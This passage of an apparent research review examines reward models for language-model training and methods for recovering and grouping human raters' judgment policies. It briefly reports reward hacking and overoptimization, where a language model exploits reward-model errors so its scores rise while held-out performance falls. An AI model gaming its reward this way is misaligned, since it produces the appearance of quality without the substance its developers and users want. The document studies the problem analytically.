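Later work confirms that similar training can leave large differences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which favored words about relationships. The gap appeared even when the preference data and training settings were identical. Training on about 100,000 comparisons was enough to narrow it, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. One-word answers are an artificial test, though the base models showed the same difference before any preference training.

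Correcting known errors may not be enough either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on examples of the behavior that a language model had exploited. The old and new reward models were about equally accurate on test data. With the new one, the language model's scores kept rising while its results on a separate evaluation rose and then fell. Most of the exploits differed from the first set.

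Test accuracy is also a poor guide to which reward model will train a language model best. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve a language model much more slowly than a less accurate one, if the more accurate one gives the language model's initial answers very similar scores. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4, even when the accuracy measure ignored errors unlikely to do harm. For preferences specific to one user, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the rankings of reward models on two other benchmarks correlated at only 0.03 and 0.14 with the rankings after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.37 for its own benchmark.

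### When the differences stay harmless

Weak optimization limits the damage. Under the standard recipe, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the answer's score, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on drift. If the reward model scores one answer a point too high, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to the others, when $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda = 0.1$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

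Optimization does not always separate the cues. If evidence and reasoning follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.8, training that follows this formula exactly raises both by the same amount and leaves their correlation unchanged. B then benefits as much as A. The danger comes from answers that depart from this pattern, such as a group with many citations and no argument, because strong optimization can make these rare answers common.

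Some errors have little effect because the language model almost never writes the answers they affect. Shang and colleagues prove that a wrong score for a sufficiently improbable answer hardly changes the course of training. Their proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, and the longer the training, the more improbable the answer must be. A wrong score for an answer with 5 on evidence and −1 on reasoning may therefore never matter. The same reasoning doesn't apply to lists, which already made up about 8% of the labeled answers. Errors can even help, because scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the model from settling on it during training.

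Differences between reward models also don't always carry over to the systems trained on them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared six reward models that were built from models closely related to the language model being trained and were trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the average scores of the resulting language models ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. Reward models built from less closely related models or trained on less similar prompts did well on the benchmark and in best-of-$n$ selection but worse in reinforcement learning.

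Developers can also collect new labels as the language model changes, so that raters see the answers it now writes. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization, although the gains leveled off after about three rounds. A and B would then see the answers on which they disagree, but pooling their labels would again hide who preferred which.

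Raters' cue weights matter least when a program can check the result. A program that compares a final answer with a known solution gives the same score whether the developer's raters value evidence or clarity. But the check may cover only part of what people want. Shang and colleagues note that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and that software tests are never complete. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning would still get full marks, and a rater like B could reasonably object.

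## How can raters' judgment policies be recovered and grouped?

To find out whether a pool contains raters like A and B, a developer would have to work out each rater's policy from that rater's judgments. Psychologists have done this for single raters since the 1950s. In the 1960s, researchers at a US Air Force laboratory added a way to sort the recovered policies into groups. Some recent methods for training reward models recover and group policies at the same time.

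### Capturing one rater's policy

The researcher first chooses the cues, which can come from the rating instructions, earlier studies or the raters themselves. *The Use of Judgement Analysis and A Modified Canonical JAN* (Houston, 1987) describes a study in which Holmes and Zedeck asked judges what qualities a set of paintings had, then used the answers as cues. The rater then judges many items, and the researcher regresses those judgments on the cue values to estimate each cue's weight. Finally, the researcher uses the regression equation to predict the rater's judgments of items left out of the regression, as Hammond did with half of the 78 patients.

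The procedure is similar for comparisons. The researcher fits the Bradley-Terry model to one rater's choices, using a weighted sum of the cues as each answer's score.

The test on new items matters because a regression always finds some pattern. If a rater's scores are pure noise, a regression with $k$ cues and $n$ items still explains $k/(n-1)$ of their variance on average. With 8 cues, that is 4% for 200 items but 47% for 18 items.

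An equation can pass this test and still give misleading weights. Suppose a rater weighs evidence and reasoning equally, the two cues correlate at 0.8, and the rater's policy explains 64% of the variance in the scores. If all the variables are standardized, both true weights are 0.42. A regression on 50 items estimates each with a standard error of about 0.15, compared with 0.09 if the cues were uncorrelated. The two errors tend to have opposite signs, so the researcher could easily get 0.57 for evidence and 0.27 for reasoning and conclude that the rater cares twice as much about evidence. Yet the estimated and true weights predict judgments that correlate at 0.99.

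Houston and Gilpin ran into this problem in 1971 with students' ratings of teachers. An equation with eight cues explained 81% of the variance in the overall ratings. Two of the cues, how well a teacher communicated the subject and how well the teacher motivated students, correlated at 0.75. With only one of them removed, the equation still explained 79%, so each seemed dispensable. With both removed, it explained 76%, a loss greater than the 5 percentage points they had decided to tolerate.

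One solution is to invent items with unrelated cues. Vincent and Hodges (1990), in *Judgment Analysis*, used random numbers to create 59 imaginary university teachers for judges to rate. But invented items can be unlike anything the raters normally see. In the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*, Tom Stewart argues that judgment research should use familiar tasks and representative conditions. Medical answers with superb citations and no reasoning would quickly reveal the difference between A and B, but raters might handle them differently from ordinary answers.

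### Asking raters for their weights

Asking raters how much each cue matters to them can produce weights that don't match their ratings, as it did with the Dow Chemical negotiators. Poor self-knowledge is one possible reason. Another is that a cue's influence also depends on how much it varies. In Houston's example, an instructor wants three tests to count equally and adds up the raw scores. If the scores have standard deviations of 4, 8 and 12, the third test affects the totals most. Two students can both total 120 points even though one averages 0.97 standard deviations above the mean and the other 2.08.

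A rater who sincerely puts safety first can still have a captured weight of zero for it if every answer in the batch was safe. When cues correlate, the captured weights may even be less accurate than the weights the rater states.

Joe Ward, one of the Air Force researchers, later developed an alternative called policy specifying. The judge builds an equation directly and revises it until the scores it produces seem right. Ward reports that judges can express interactions between cues more easily this way than through policy capturing.

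### When a policy is not a weighted sum

Interactions are common in real judgments. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) analyzed all 75,859 reviews of the 19,494 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. Reviewers score a paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, then give it an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

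Kitch and Shah fitted a single function to all the reviewers. They assumed only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. They added a penalty that pulled the function toward a weighted sum, and chose its strength using held-out reviews. The best strength was zero, and an exact weighted sum had the largest error of all the settings they tried. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, but about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4.

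This suggests that reviewers want a paper to be good in every respect, much as a medical answer may need both evidence and reasoning. But the same pattern would appear if reviewers added up the criteria and then spread good papers more widely over the rating scale. The result also describes the reviewers as a group. Evidence about individuals comes from a 2025 study, cited by Kitch and Shah, in which Keswani and colleagues asked 20 people how they would set priorities for kidney transplants. Half used thresholds or other nonlinear rules.

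The average gap between a reviewer's rating and the fitted function's rating was 0.9 points. Kitch and Shah estimate that replacing every rating with the function's value would change 16% of decisions if the conference accepted the papers with the highest average ratings. We can't tell from these gaps how many policies the reviewers have, because a gap may come from a lasting difference between reviewers, from inconsistency or from something the three criteria leave out.

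In a comparison using reviews of ICLR 2024 papers, the smallest mean squared error any function of this kind could achieve was 1.25 for the human reviewers, 0.32 for GPT-4o and 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama is a single AI rater, yet its ratings were almost as hard to predict from its own criterion scores as those of all the human reviewers together. Large unexplained variation is therefore weak evidence that a pool contains several policies.

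A weighted sum can predict well even when it has the wrong form. On 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019, the more flexible method reduced prediction error by only 12%, but it reduced the estimated distance from the best possible function by 69%. So a weighted sum may predict ratings well enough and still be a poor description of how people reach them.

Kitch and Shah also prove that regression can rank two cues wrongly when the policy is not a weighted sum. Suppose a rater calls an answer sound only if both its evidence and its reasoning are good. The batch has 100 answers good on both, 100 good on neither, 100 with only good evidence and 25 with only good reasoning. The regression gives evidence a weight of 0.29 and reasoning a weight of 0.71, although the rater treats them identically. Swapping the last two counts would swap the weights.

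### Judgment Analysis

Judgment Analysis, or JAN, grew out of a staffing problem. The Air Force wanted to assign people to jobs in the most valuable way, but nobody knew how valuable each person would be in each job. According to Ward, the researchers replied that in that case the Air Force could do without its career counselors and assign people at random. Since the counselors were probably doing better than that, the researchers fitted regressions to their judgments and used the predictions as the missing values. Ward, Ray Christal and Bob Bottenberg later added a way to find out how many different policies a set of judges had:

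1. Fit a separate equation to each rater's judgments. Calculate the overall $R^2$, the share of the variance in all the judgments that these equations explain together.
2. Treat each rater as a group of one. For every pair of groups, work out how much the overall $R^2$ would fall if one equation had to serve both.
3. Merge the pair with the smallest loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a single group remains, then choose the last stage before the loss jumps.

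In this example with invented figures, four raters score the same medical answers. The two cues and each rater's scores are standardized, and the cues are uncorrelated, so a rater's $R^2$ is the sum of their squared cue weights.

| Rater | Weight on evidence | Weight on reasoning | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

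The overall $R^2$ starts at the average of the last column. A group's shared equation uses the average of its members' weights, and merging groups $g$ and $h$ costs

$$\frac{p_g\, p_h}{p_g + p_h}\sum_i (b_{gi} - b_{hi})^2$$

where $p_g$ and $p_h$ are the groups' shares of all the raters, and $b_{gi}$ and $b_{hi}$ are their weights on cue $i$.

| Stage | Groups | Overall $R^2$ | Loss from the merger |
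|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.658 | |
| 2 | (1, 2), 3, 4 | 0.655 | 0.003 |
| 3 | (1, 2), (3, 4) | 0.649 | 0.006 |
| 4 | (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.483 | 0.166 |

The first two mergers add almost no loss and the third adds a lot, so the researcher stops at stage 3 with two policies. Ward and Hook recommended looking for a sharp increase like this. Houston and Gilpin proposed a fixed rule of stopping before the total loss exceeds 0.05. A significance test is less useful here because, with enough judgments, even a trivial loss is statistically significant.

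The result depends on the items as well as the raters. If the cues correlate at 0.8 and the four raters keep the same weights, the total loss from merging them all is only 0.036. The 0.05 rule would then yield a single policy.

This may have affected Houston and Gilpin's study of teachers, which treated the students at each of seven colleges as one judge. A single equation for all seven lost only 0.025, so they concluded that the colleges shared one policy. But every pair of cues correlated at more than 0.4, and combining each college's students hid any differences between individuals.

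### How reliable is JAN?

Vincent and Hodges found much more variety with their randomly generated profiles. Ten business-school faculty members and administrators judged how much merit pay each imaginary teacher deserved, using six cues. The overall $R^2$ was 0.75 with a separate equation for each judge and 0.43 with one equation for everybody. Stopping before the total loss passed 0.05 left five policies. Five judges relied on both teaching measures and on research, two used student evaluations and research, one used only student evaluations, and one used only research.

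The fifth policy belonged to a judge whose equation had an $R^2$ of 0.14. Random ratings would give about 0.10 with six cues and 59 profiles, so this judge may have had no stable policy. JAN treats a rater whose ratings no equation predicts as a separate group, and Vincent and Hodges suggest interviewing such a judge before deciding what to do.

Overfitting can also create false groups. In another of Houston's examples, four staff members of an education project ranked 18 schools and scored each school on eight characteristics. Merging the four into two groups with JAN reduced the fit by 0.038, and merging those two groups reduced it by another 0.068, so the investigators concluded that there were two policies. But each equation had nine parameters fitted to only 18 schools, and going from four equations to one removes 27 parameters. Even if all four people had shared one policy, overfitting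 alone would produce a drop of about 0.12. This is slightly more than the total observed drop of 0.106, so the data provide no real evidence of a second policy.

In 1970 Dudycha used simulated judges to test how well JAN recovers policies and groups. According to Houston, the grouping began to break down with fewer than 200 items, or fewer than 100 when there were ten or more cues. It seems odd that more cues would require fewer items, though extra cues may give the policies more room to differ. Houston recommends at least 100 items per judge and no more than ten cues, but also says the practical number of items is 30 to 60. Probably few published studies have met Dudycha's standard.

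JAN can also miss a minority. In the invented example, the loss from the final merger is $p(1-p) \times 0.66$, where $p$ is the smaller group's share of the raters. The loss is 0.166 when the two groups are equal in size, but it falls below 0.05 when the smaller group has less than about 8% of the raters. The 0.05 rule would then merge the minority into the majority, even though their policies differ as much as they do when the groups are equal.

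### Mixtures of reward models

The modern counterpart of JAN is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. The developer chooses a number of groups, $K$, and trains one reward model per group without knowing in advance who belongs where. Let $L_{ik}$ be the probability that reward model $k$ gives to all of rater $i$'s choices, found by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices. If $q_k$ is the share of raters in group $k$, the probability that rater $i$ belongs to it is

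$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{q_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j L_{ij}}$$

Training uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates these probabilities from the current reward models. The second retrains each reward model $k$ on all the labels, weighting rater $i$'s labels by $\gamma_{ik}$. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but the process can settle on a poor solution, so it's wise to run it from several starting points.

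For example, a rater makes ten comparisons on which two reward models disagree. Each model gives a probability of 0.7 to the answer it favors, and the rater agrees with the first model eight times. The rater's choices are $(0.7/0.3)^6$, or about 161, times as likely under the first model as under the second. If the two groups are equally large, the probability that the rater belongs to the first is 99.4%. After a single comparison in which the rater agreed with the first model, it would be 70%.

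JAN estimates every rater's equation separately, so errors in those equations carry over into the groups. A mixture model can combine the labels of similar raters while grouping them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this advantage in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* with PREC, a method for training robots to suit different users. They simulated 30 users, each of whom marked 50 short movement sequences as good or bad. The users weighted three qualities differently, including stability and energy efficiency.

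PREC assigns each user to the group whose reward model fits best. It also counts the user's labels at 5% in every other group, so that a small group's reward model doesn't overfit. Kim and colleagues compared PREC with fitting a separate regression to each user and then clustering the weights. They used the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when users' true weights are much nearer to those of their own group than to those of any other.

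PREC scored 0.64 with two groups and 0.54 with five, while the separate regressions scored 0.62 and 0.27. The separate regressions did worse even though they used the three true qualities as cues, while PREC had to learn its own features. But the users were simulated and all followed a weighted sum, so the result shows only that the method can work under favorable conditions.

### Mixtures that do not group raters

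Some methods that look similar do not sort raters. In *MiCRo* (2025), Shen, Yao and colleagues trained mixtures on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, in which answers have ratings on attributes such as correctness, verbosity and humor. They turned each attribute's ratings into comparisons and removed the attribute's name, so the hidden context was the attribute. The mixture weights depended on the prompt. In a second stage, the method learned from 50 comparisons per attribute that came with a description of what the user wanted.

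Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of training can remove when the labels come from different groups. Their bound on this error is relative to a model that is given the group behind each label. The same bound applies to a mixture whose only inputs are the prompt and the two answers, because it is not given the group either. To do better, the mixture needs more information about the user, which the second stage supplies.

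*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used labels from crowdworkers who compared robot movements. Its reward model adds the scores of four components, called experts, into one total, weighting each expert according to the movement being scored. The result is a single, flexible reward function, so it cannot represent two raters who disagree about the same pair.

| Method | Labels | What it sorts | Groups or parts | Result |
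|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | Good or bad, from 30 simulated users | Users | 2, 3 or 5 | Silhouette of 0.54 with five groups, against 0.27 for separate regressions |
| MiCRo | Comparisons made from attribute ratings | Prompts and descriptions of users' wishes | 10 for RPR, 5 for HelpSteer2 | 82.2% of RPR pairs correct, against 65.9% for one reward model; 78.3% against 76.3% on HelpSteer2 |
| PrefMoE | Comparisons from pools of 100 or 10 people | Movements | 4 | Average score of 84.3 on walking and running tasks, against 77.4 with one expert; 74.6% success in handling objects, against 73.4% |

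MiCRo's large gain on RPR is partly due to the training data, from which the researchers had removed every pair on which all the attributes agreed. This makes the task especially hard for a single reward model. After training on a large set of ordinary comparisons instead, MiCRo ranked 81.1% of the same test pairs correctly and a single reward model ranked 80.0%.

PrefMoE's gain seems related to differences between raters. Yuan and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how many people made them. PrefMoE's advantage over a single expert was negligible with 10 people and grew as the pool increased to 100. Their explanations for particular tasks are less convincing. For example, they explain why one expert beat four in a medium-sized maze, but four experts scored higher in their table, 65.1 to 60.4.

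### Low-rank reward models

Groups are a crude description if most raters fall somewhere between the extremes. A low-rank reward model instead gives each rater a personal combination of a few shared scores:

$$r_i(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{ik}\, s_k(y)$$

All raters share the scores $s_1$ to $s_d$, and $u_{ik}$ is how much score $k$ counts for rater $i$. The model is called "low-rank" because it rebuilds the table of every rater's score for every answer from only $d$ shared scores. If $s_1$ measures evidence and $s_2$ measures reasoning, rater A has the weights 1 and 0, B has 0 and 1, and a rater who values both equally has 0.5 and 0.5. Sorting raters into groups is the special case in which each rater has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0.

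A new rater's position consists of only $d$ numbers, so a few labels may be enough to estimate it. Shen and colleagues used 16 labeled examples per attribute to set the weights on MiCRo's reward models, and the combination ranked 89.7% of RPR pairs correctly, compared with 82.2% when the weights were based on a description of the user's wishes. However, the labeled examples came from the test data, which may have inflated the result. Shen and colleagues also mention a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues that uses principal component analysis to extract shared dimensions without training new reward models. That method's results depend on the model that turns the text into numbers.

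The shared scores don't have a fixed meaning. If evidence and reasoning were replaced with their sum and difference, and each rater's weights were changed to match, the predictions would be exactly the same. A researcher therefore can't assume that any rater uses the first dimension as a cue.

### The data that grouping requires

Recovering raters' policies first requires recording who gave each label. If the labels are anonymous, we can't distinguish A and B from raters who toss a coin. Neither MiCRo nor PrefMoE uses rater identities. Some methods, such as NUTMEG, a statistical model of annotator disagreement, take the groups as given, but raters of the same age or nationality don't necessarily share a policy.

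Each rater must also label enough items on which the policies disagree. When the cues correlate at 0.8, A and B disagree on only 20% of pairs. A rater would then have to make about 50 ordinary comparisons to yield the ten informative ones in the example above. A developer could reduce the number of labels needed by choosing pairs in which the cues conflict.

Third, raters must judge at least some of the same items. *Application of Judgment Analysis to Interrater Comparisons* compares the policies of two nurses who predicted infants' future performance from a test of newborn behavior. Its data only illustrate the method because the nurses rated different infants, so a difference between their equations could come from the infants rather than from the nurses' policies.

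Raters can be grouped even if they judged different items, as long as the equation has the right form. This is why PREC could group users who had labeled different movements. If the form is wrong, two raters who share the policy of requiring both good evidence and good reasoning would get opposite weights if one saw many answers with only good evidence and the other saw many with only good reasoning. JAN could then put them in different groups. Having everyone judge a common set of items would reveal the mistake, since the two raters would give the same judgments.

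### Are the groups real?

The right number of groups depends partly on their purpose. Shen and colleagues found that MiCRo performed worse with too few reward models but changed little with too many. They suggest merging models whose predictions are highly correlated. Extra groups matter more if a developer wants to report how many points of view a pool contains. Kim and colleagues leave the number to the company that deploys the robots, because every additional version needs its own safety checks. This is a sensible reason to choose three groups, but it isn't evidence that users fall into three types.

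Clustering methods always produce groups, even when raters vary continuously. If raters' weights are spread evenly from all weight on evidence to all weight on reasoning, splitting them in the middle accounts for 75% of the variance in the weights, even though the two raters closest to the split, one on each side, are nearly identical. Three groups account for 89% and four for 94%. A researcher can simulate such a continuum and check whether the real data form clearer groups than the simulation does.

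Groups can also reflect how raters use the scale. If JAN works with raw scores, it may put a lenient and a strict rater with the same priorities in different groups. Standardizing each rater's scores removes this difference, but an inconsistent rater then gets smaller weights than a consistent one with the same priorities. In a Bradley-Terry mixture, one group may contain just the raters who choose more decisively. Good-or-bad labels have a similar weakness, because a strict user will mark fewer items as good. Kim and colleagues gave all their simulated users the same threshold, so their test could not show whether PREC separates users who differ only in strictness.

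Resampling shows how much the groups depend on chance. The researcher randomly splits each rater's labels into two halves, groups the raters separately using each half, and checks whether the same people end up together. This check must correct for chance agreement, because two random divisions of the raters into two equal groups will agree on about half of all pairs of raters. Repeating the analysis with different samples of raters shows whether a few people determine the result. A stable division can still come from policies that vary along a continuum, because raters near opposite ends will be separated every time and only those near the middle will switch groups.

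The researcher can test whether the groups meet the definition of a policy cluster by predicting each rater's judgments of new items with three equations: one fitted to all raters, one fitted to the rater's group and one fitted to the rater alone. In a real cluster, the group equation predicts clearly better than the equation for all raters and nearly as well as the rater's own. With few labels per rater, it may even predict better than the rater's own equation, which is fitted to less data. The most informative new items are those on which the groups should disagree. If one group relies on evidence, its members should prefer a well-cited but poorly argued answer to a well-argued but poorly cited one, even on a medical topic that none of them has rated before.

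## What would show that a policy difference is a difference in values?

Suppose a pool of raters contains two policy clusters, one relying on evidence and the other on reasoning. The clusters describe how the raters judge, but not why. Rater A may rely on evidence because A believes well-cited answers are usually right, which specialists could check. Rater B may rely on reasoning because B thinks patients should be able to follow an argument and decide for themselves. Counting right and wrong answers would not settle whether B is right about that.

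### Five sources of difference

People often sort disagreement between raters into values and noise. That division is too coarse, because at least five things can make two raters judge the same answer differently:

1. **Inconsistency.** A rater gives an answer 8 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon.
2. **Use of the scale.** Two raters think equally well of an answer, but one gives it 9 and the other, who saves 9 for near perfection, gives it 7.
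3. **Reading of the instructions.** The instructions say to rate "quality". One rater takes this to mean correct medical advice, and another takes it to mean advice that would help a worried patient.
4. **Belief about what a cue indicates.** One rater thinks answers with many citations are usually sound, while another thinks the citations are often decoration.
5. **Value placed on what a cue indicates.** Two raters agree that one answer is slightly less reliable than another and much easier to understand, but only one of them thinks this is a good trade.

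The list isn't complete. A rater who can't tell a strong trial from a weak one may ignore evidence for lack of skill.

If A picks the better-cited answer every time the same pair comes up, inconsistency cannot explain the choice, but everything else on the list still could. A rater can be consistently lenient, misread the same instruction on every item, or hold a false belief about citations for years. *Error Parsing* (Hall and Oppenheimer, 2015) divides errors of judgment into noise, cue weighting and inconsistency, but misread instructions, mistaken beliefs and different values can all produce the same cue weights.

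### Does equal accuracy rule out values?

Equal accuracy can rule out a difference in values between two raters only if both accept the criterion used to measure accuracy. If they do, one can argue that they track the same thing equally well and differ only in the cues they use.

Suppose A defines a good answer as one that is well supported, and B defines it as one that is clearly reasoned. As before, A's judgment is $x_1$, B's is $x_2$, and the two cues have equal variance and correlate at 0.8. Each rater's accuracy then depends on whose definition of a good answer we use.

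| Definition of a good answer | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A's: evidence only | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B's: reasoning only | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both, with evidence counting double | 0.98 | 0.91 |

A and B are equally accurate if we judge each by their own definition of accuracy, or both by the equally weighted one. But choosing equal weights means deciding that evidence and reasoning matter equally, which A and B may disagree about. Their equal accuracy under those weights follows from that decision, so it can't be evidence about their values.

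Raters who share a criterion can still differ in values, because they may disagree about which mistakes are worse. Dhami and Mumpower describe a 1996 book in which Kenneth Hammond argued that any yes-or-no decision under irreducible uncertainty risks both false positives and false negatives. Suppose two raters each sort 50 sound and 50 unsound medical answers. The first approves 45 of the sound answers and 15 of the unsound ones. The second approves 35 sound answers and 5 unsound ones. Both are right about 80 answers, but the first approves three times as many unsound answers, and the second rejects three times as many sound ones. The second rater may think that approving an unsound medical answer does more harm than rejecting a sound one.

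Equal accuracy is therefore evidence against a difference in values only if the raters agree on the criterion and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Even then it is weak evidence, because with a flat maximum, many policies are equally accurate and raters can choose among them on other grounds.

### Splitting the variation into parts

If several raters score the same answers more than once, a researcher can measure some of the sources separately. The usual model writes each score as a sum:

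$$y_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $y_{ijt}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu$ is the average of all scores. The item effect $a_i$ is how far above or below that average raters as a group score the item. The rater effect $b_j$ is how lenient or strict the rater is overall. The rater-by-item effect $c_{ij}$ is how much better or worse the rater judges the item than the first three terms predict, and $e_{ijt}$ is the part of the score that changes from one occasion to the next.

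In this invented example, A and B each score four medical answers twice.

| Answer | A, first time | A, second time | B, first time | B, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, clear reasoning | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Strong evidence, unclear reasoning | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak evidence, clear reasoning | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Weak evidence, unclear reasoning | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The 16 scores have an average of 6 and a variance of 6. The answers' averages are 8, 6, 6 and 4, which have a variance of 2. A averages 7 and B averages 5, which gives a variance of 1 between raters. The second answer, which A scores 9 on average, shows the rater-by-item part. The answer's average is 6 and A is 1 point more lenient than the overall average, so the first three terms predict 7, and A's regard for strong evidence adds the other 2. Squaring the departures from these predicted averages and averaging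 them over both raters and all four answers gives 2. Each score is also 1 point from that rater's average for the answer, which adds a variance of 1 for occasion.

| Part | Variance | Share | Name in *Noise* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 2 | 33% | None, since raters agree on it |
| Rater | 1 | 17% | Level noise |
| Rater by item | 2 | 33% | Stable pattern noise |
| Occasion | 1 | 17% | Occasion noise |

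These figures describe only the 16 scores. Estimating the four parts for a whole pool takes many more raters and answers, and a correction for chance.

Without the repeated scores, the company could not separate the rater-by-item and occasion parts. After removing the item and rater effects, it would find a remaining variance of 1 from the first round alone and 5 from the second alone. The average, 3, is the sum of the two parts. If the company saw only one round, it might conclude that A and B hardly differ or that they differ enormously, depending on which round it saw.

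Even with repeated scores, the rater-by-item part combines values with misread instructions, beliefs about cues, and some differences in how raters use the scale, so it can't be read as a measure of values. If one rater gives two answers 2 and 8 and another gives them 4 and 6, they agree on the order and the average, but the difference in spread shows up as a rater-by-item effect.

How much of the variation in judgments is shared also depends on the question. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that judgments of how masculine a face looks varied more with the face than with the observer's idiosyncrasies, while the reverse was true for trustworthiness. It also found that making people answer yes or no increased the shared part.

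### Why some people call values noise

*SCATTER_THE_PAGES* (2023) quotes an example from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* in which a judge is harsher than average overall but relatively lenient toward white-collar criminals. Kahneman and his coauthors call this pattern noise, but the judge may have a considered view about how society should punish fraud.

They take this view because they look at judgments from the organization's position. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview about the book, Kahneman says that judges should be interchangeable, so a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge happens to be free. Sibony stresses that noise is defined as "unwanted" variability. He accepts that variability is sometimes desirable, but not in professional judgments such as a diagnosis, where two doctors who disagree can't both be right.

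So a difference can express a judge's values and also be noise for the court. Sibony says that about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance and the rest is noise, including each manager's idiosyncratic response to each employee. If one manager prizes teamwork and another prizes sales, some of what Sibony calls noise is a disagreement about what good performance is, and the company still has to decide which it wants to reward.

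For AI ratings, too, how to label a difference between raters depends on the purpose of the ratings. A developer who wants every rater to apply one safety rule has reason to treat A's and B's differences as unwanted, but if the goal is to learn what different users prefer, treating them that way would discard the information the developer needs.

### A test for each source

**Re-rating** measures inconsistency. The researcher hides duplicates among the other items, far enough apart that raters don't remember their first answer. In a study of British judges' bail decisions that Dhami and Mumpower describe, seven of the 41 hypothetical cases were duplicates. Such studies have generally found only moderate correlations between most people's first and second judgments. If A and B differ from each other no more than each differs from their own earlier ratings, there may be no policy difference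 to explain. Hammond's group studied this kind of false disagreement.

**Rescaling** tests whether raters use the scale differently. The researcher can adjust each rater's scores to the same average and spread, or ask raters to rank the answers. Sunstein (2025), in *Noisy Law*, distinguishes category scales, which have limits and verbal labels, from magnitude scales. Money is a magnitude scale with no upper limit, and people have little idea what a given point on it means. Sunstein reports that, in research on punitive damages, people of different incomes, ages, races and levels of education largely made the same moral judgments about personal injury cases. But the dollar awards chosen by one group of six or 12 people were a poor predictor of another group's. Someone who saw only the awards could have mistaken the differences between them for deep moral disagreement.

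If A still ranks the better-cited answer first and B still ranks it second after rescaling, their use of the scale doesn't explain the disagreement. Rescaling can also remove a real difference in judgment, because a rater who gives everything low scores may sincerely think all the answers are bad.

**Clarifying the instructions** shows whether raters understood the task differently. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend running a small pilot study and asking whether a clearer task would resolve the disagreements. How much disagreement should remain depends on the task. Counting the words in a document has one right answer. Classifying an ambiguous image leaves room for some reasonable disagreement even under good guidelines, and deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the rater's own experience and beliefs.

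Evaluators who agree after a clarification may still have different values, because raters can follow a rule that they think is wrong. Kraus and Kroll recount an attempt by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles to classify violence on television. The researchers' detailed rules produced high agreement, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. If A and B agree once the instructions say to judge only medical correctness, either they had read "quality" differently or B has set a value aside because the company asked. Asking them afterwards which instructions they would have written could help distinguish these explanations.

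Evidence about a cue can show that an evaluator's policy rests on a belief. Suppose specialists check 200 answers and find that the well-cited ones are no more likely to be sound. If A sees this result and then gives citations less weight, A's policy rested at least partly on a belief. If A does not change, A may value citations for another reason, such as letting readers check the claims, or may distrust the specialists. An unchanged policy therefore doesn't prove a difference in values.

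**Trade-off questions** test values directly by fixing the facts. For example, a researcher could ask A and B to choose between an AI system whose advice is correct 95% of the time and understood by 60% of patients, and one whose advice is correct 90% of the time and understood by 80%. If A picks the first, B picks the second and both accept the figures, their beliefs about citations can't explain why they chose differently.

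The researcher can then vary the second system's reliability to find where each rater switches. If A accepts the second system only at 93% or above, A will give up at most 2 percentage points of correctness for 20 points of understanding. If B accepts it down to 85%, B will give up up to 10 points, so B values understanding relative to correctness five times as much as A does.

Answers to these questions can still depend on factual beliefs. B may assume that patients who don't understand their advice will skip treatment, while A assumes they will ask a doctor. The researcher would have to specify these consequences too. A difference that remains after several such rounds is good evidence of a difference in values. A difference that has only passed the other four tests is weaker evidence, since it could come from skill or from a cue nobody recorded.

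### The Denver ammunition study

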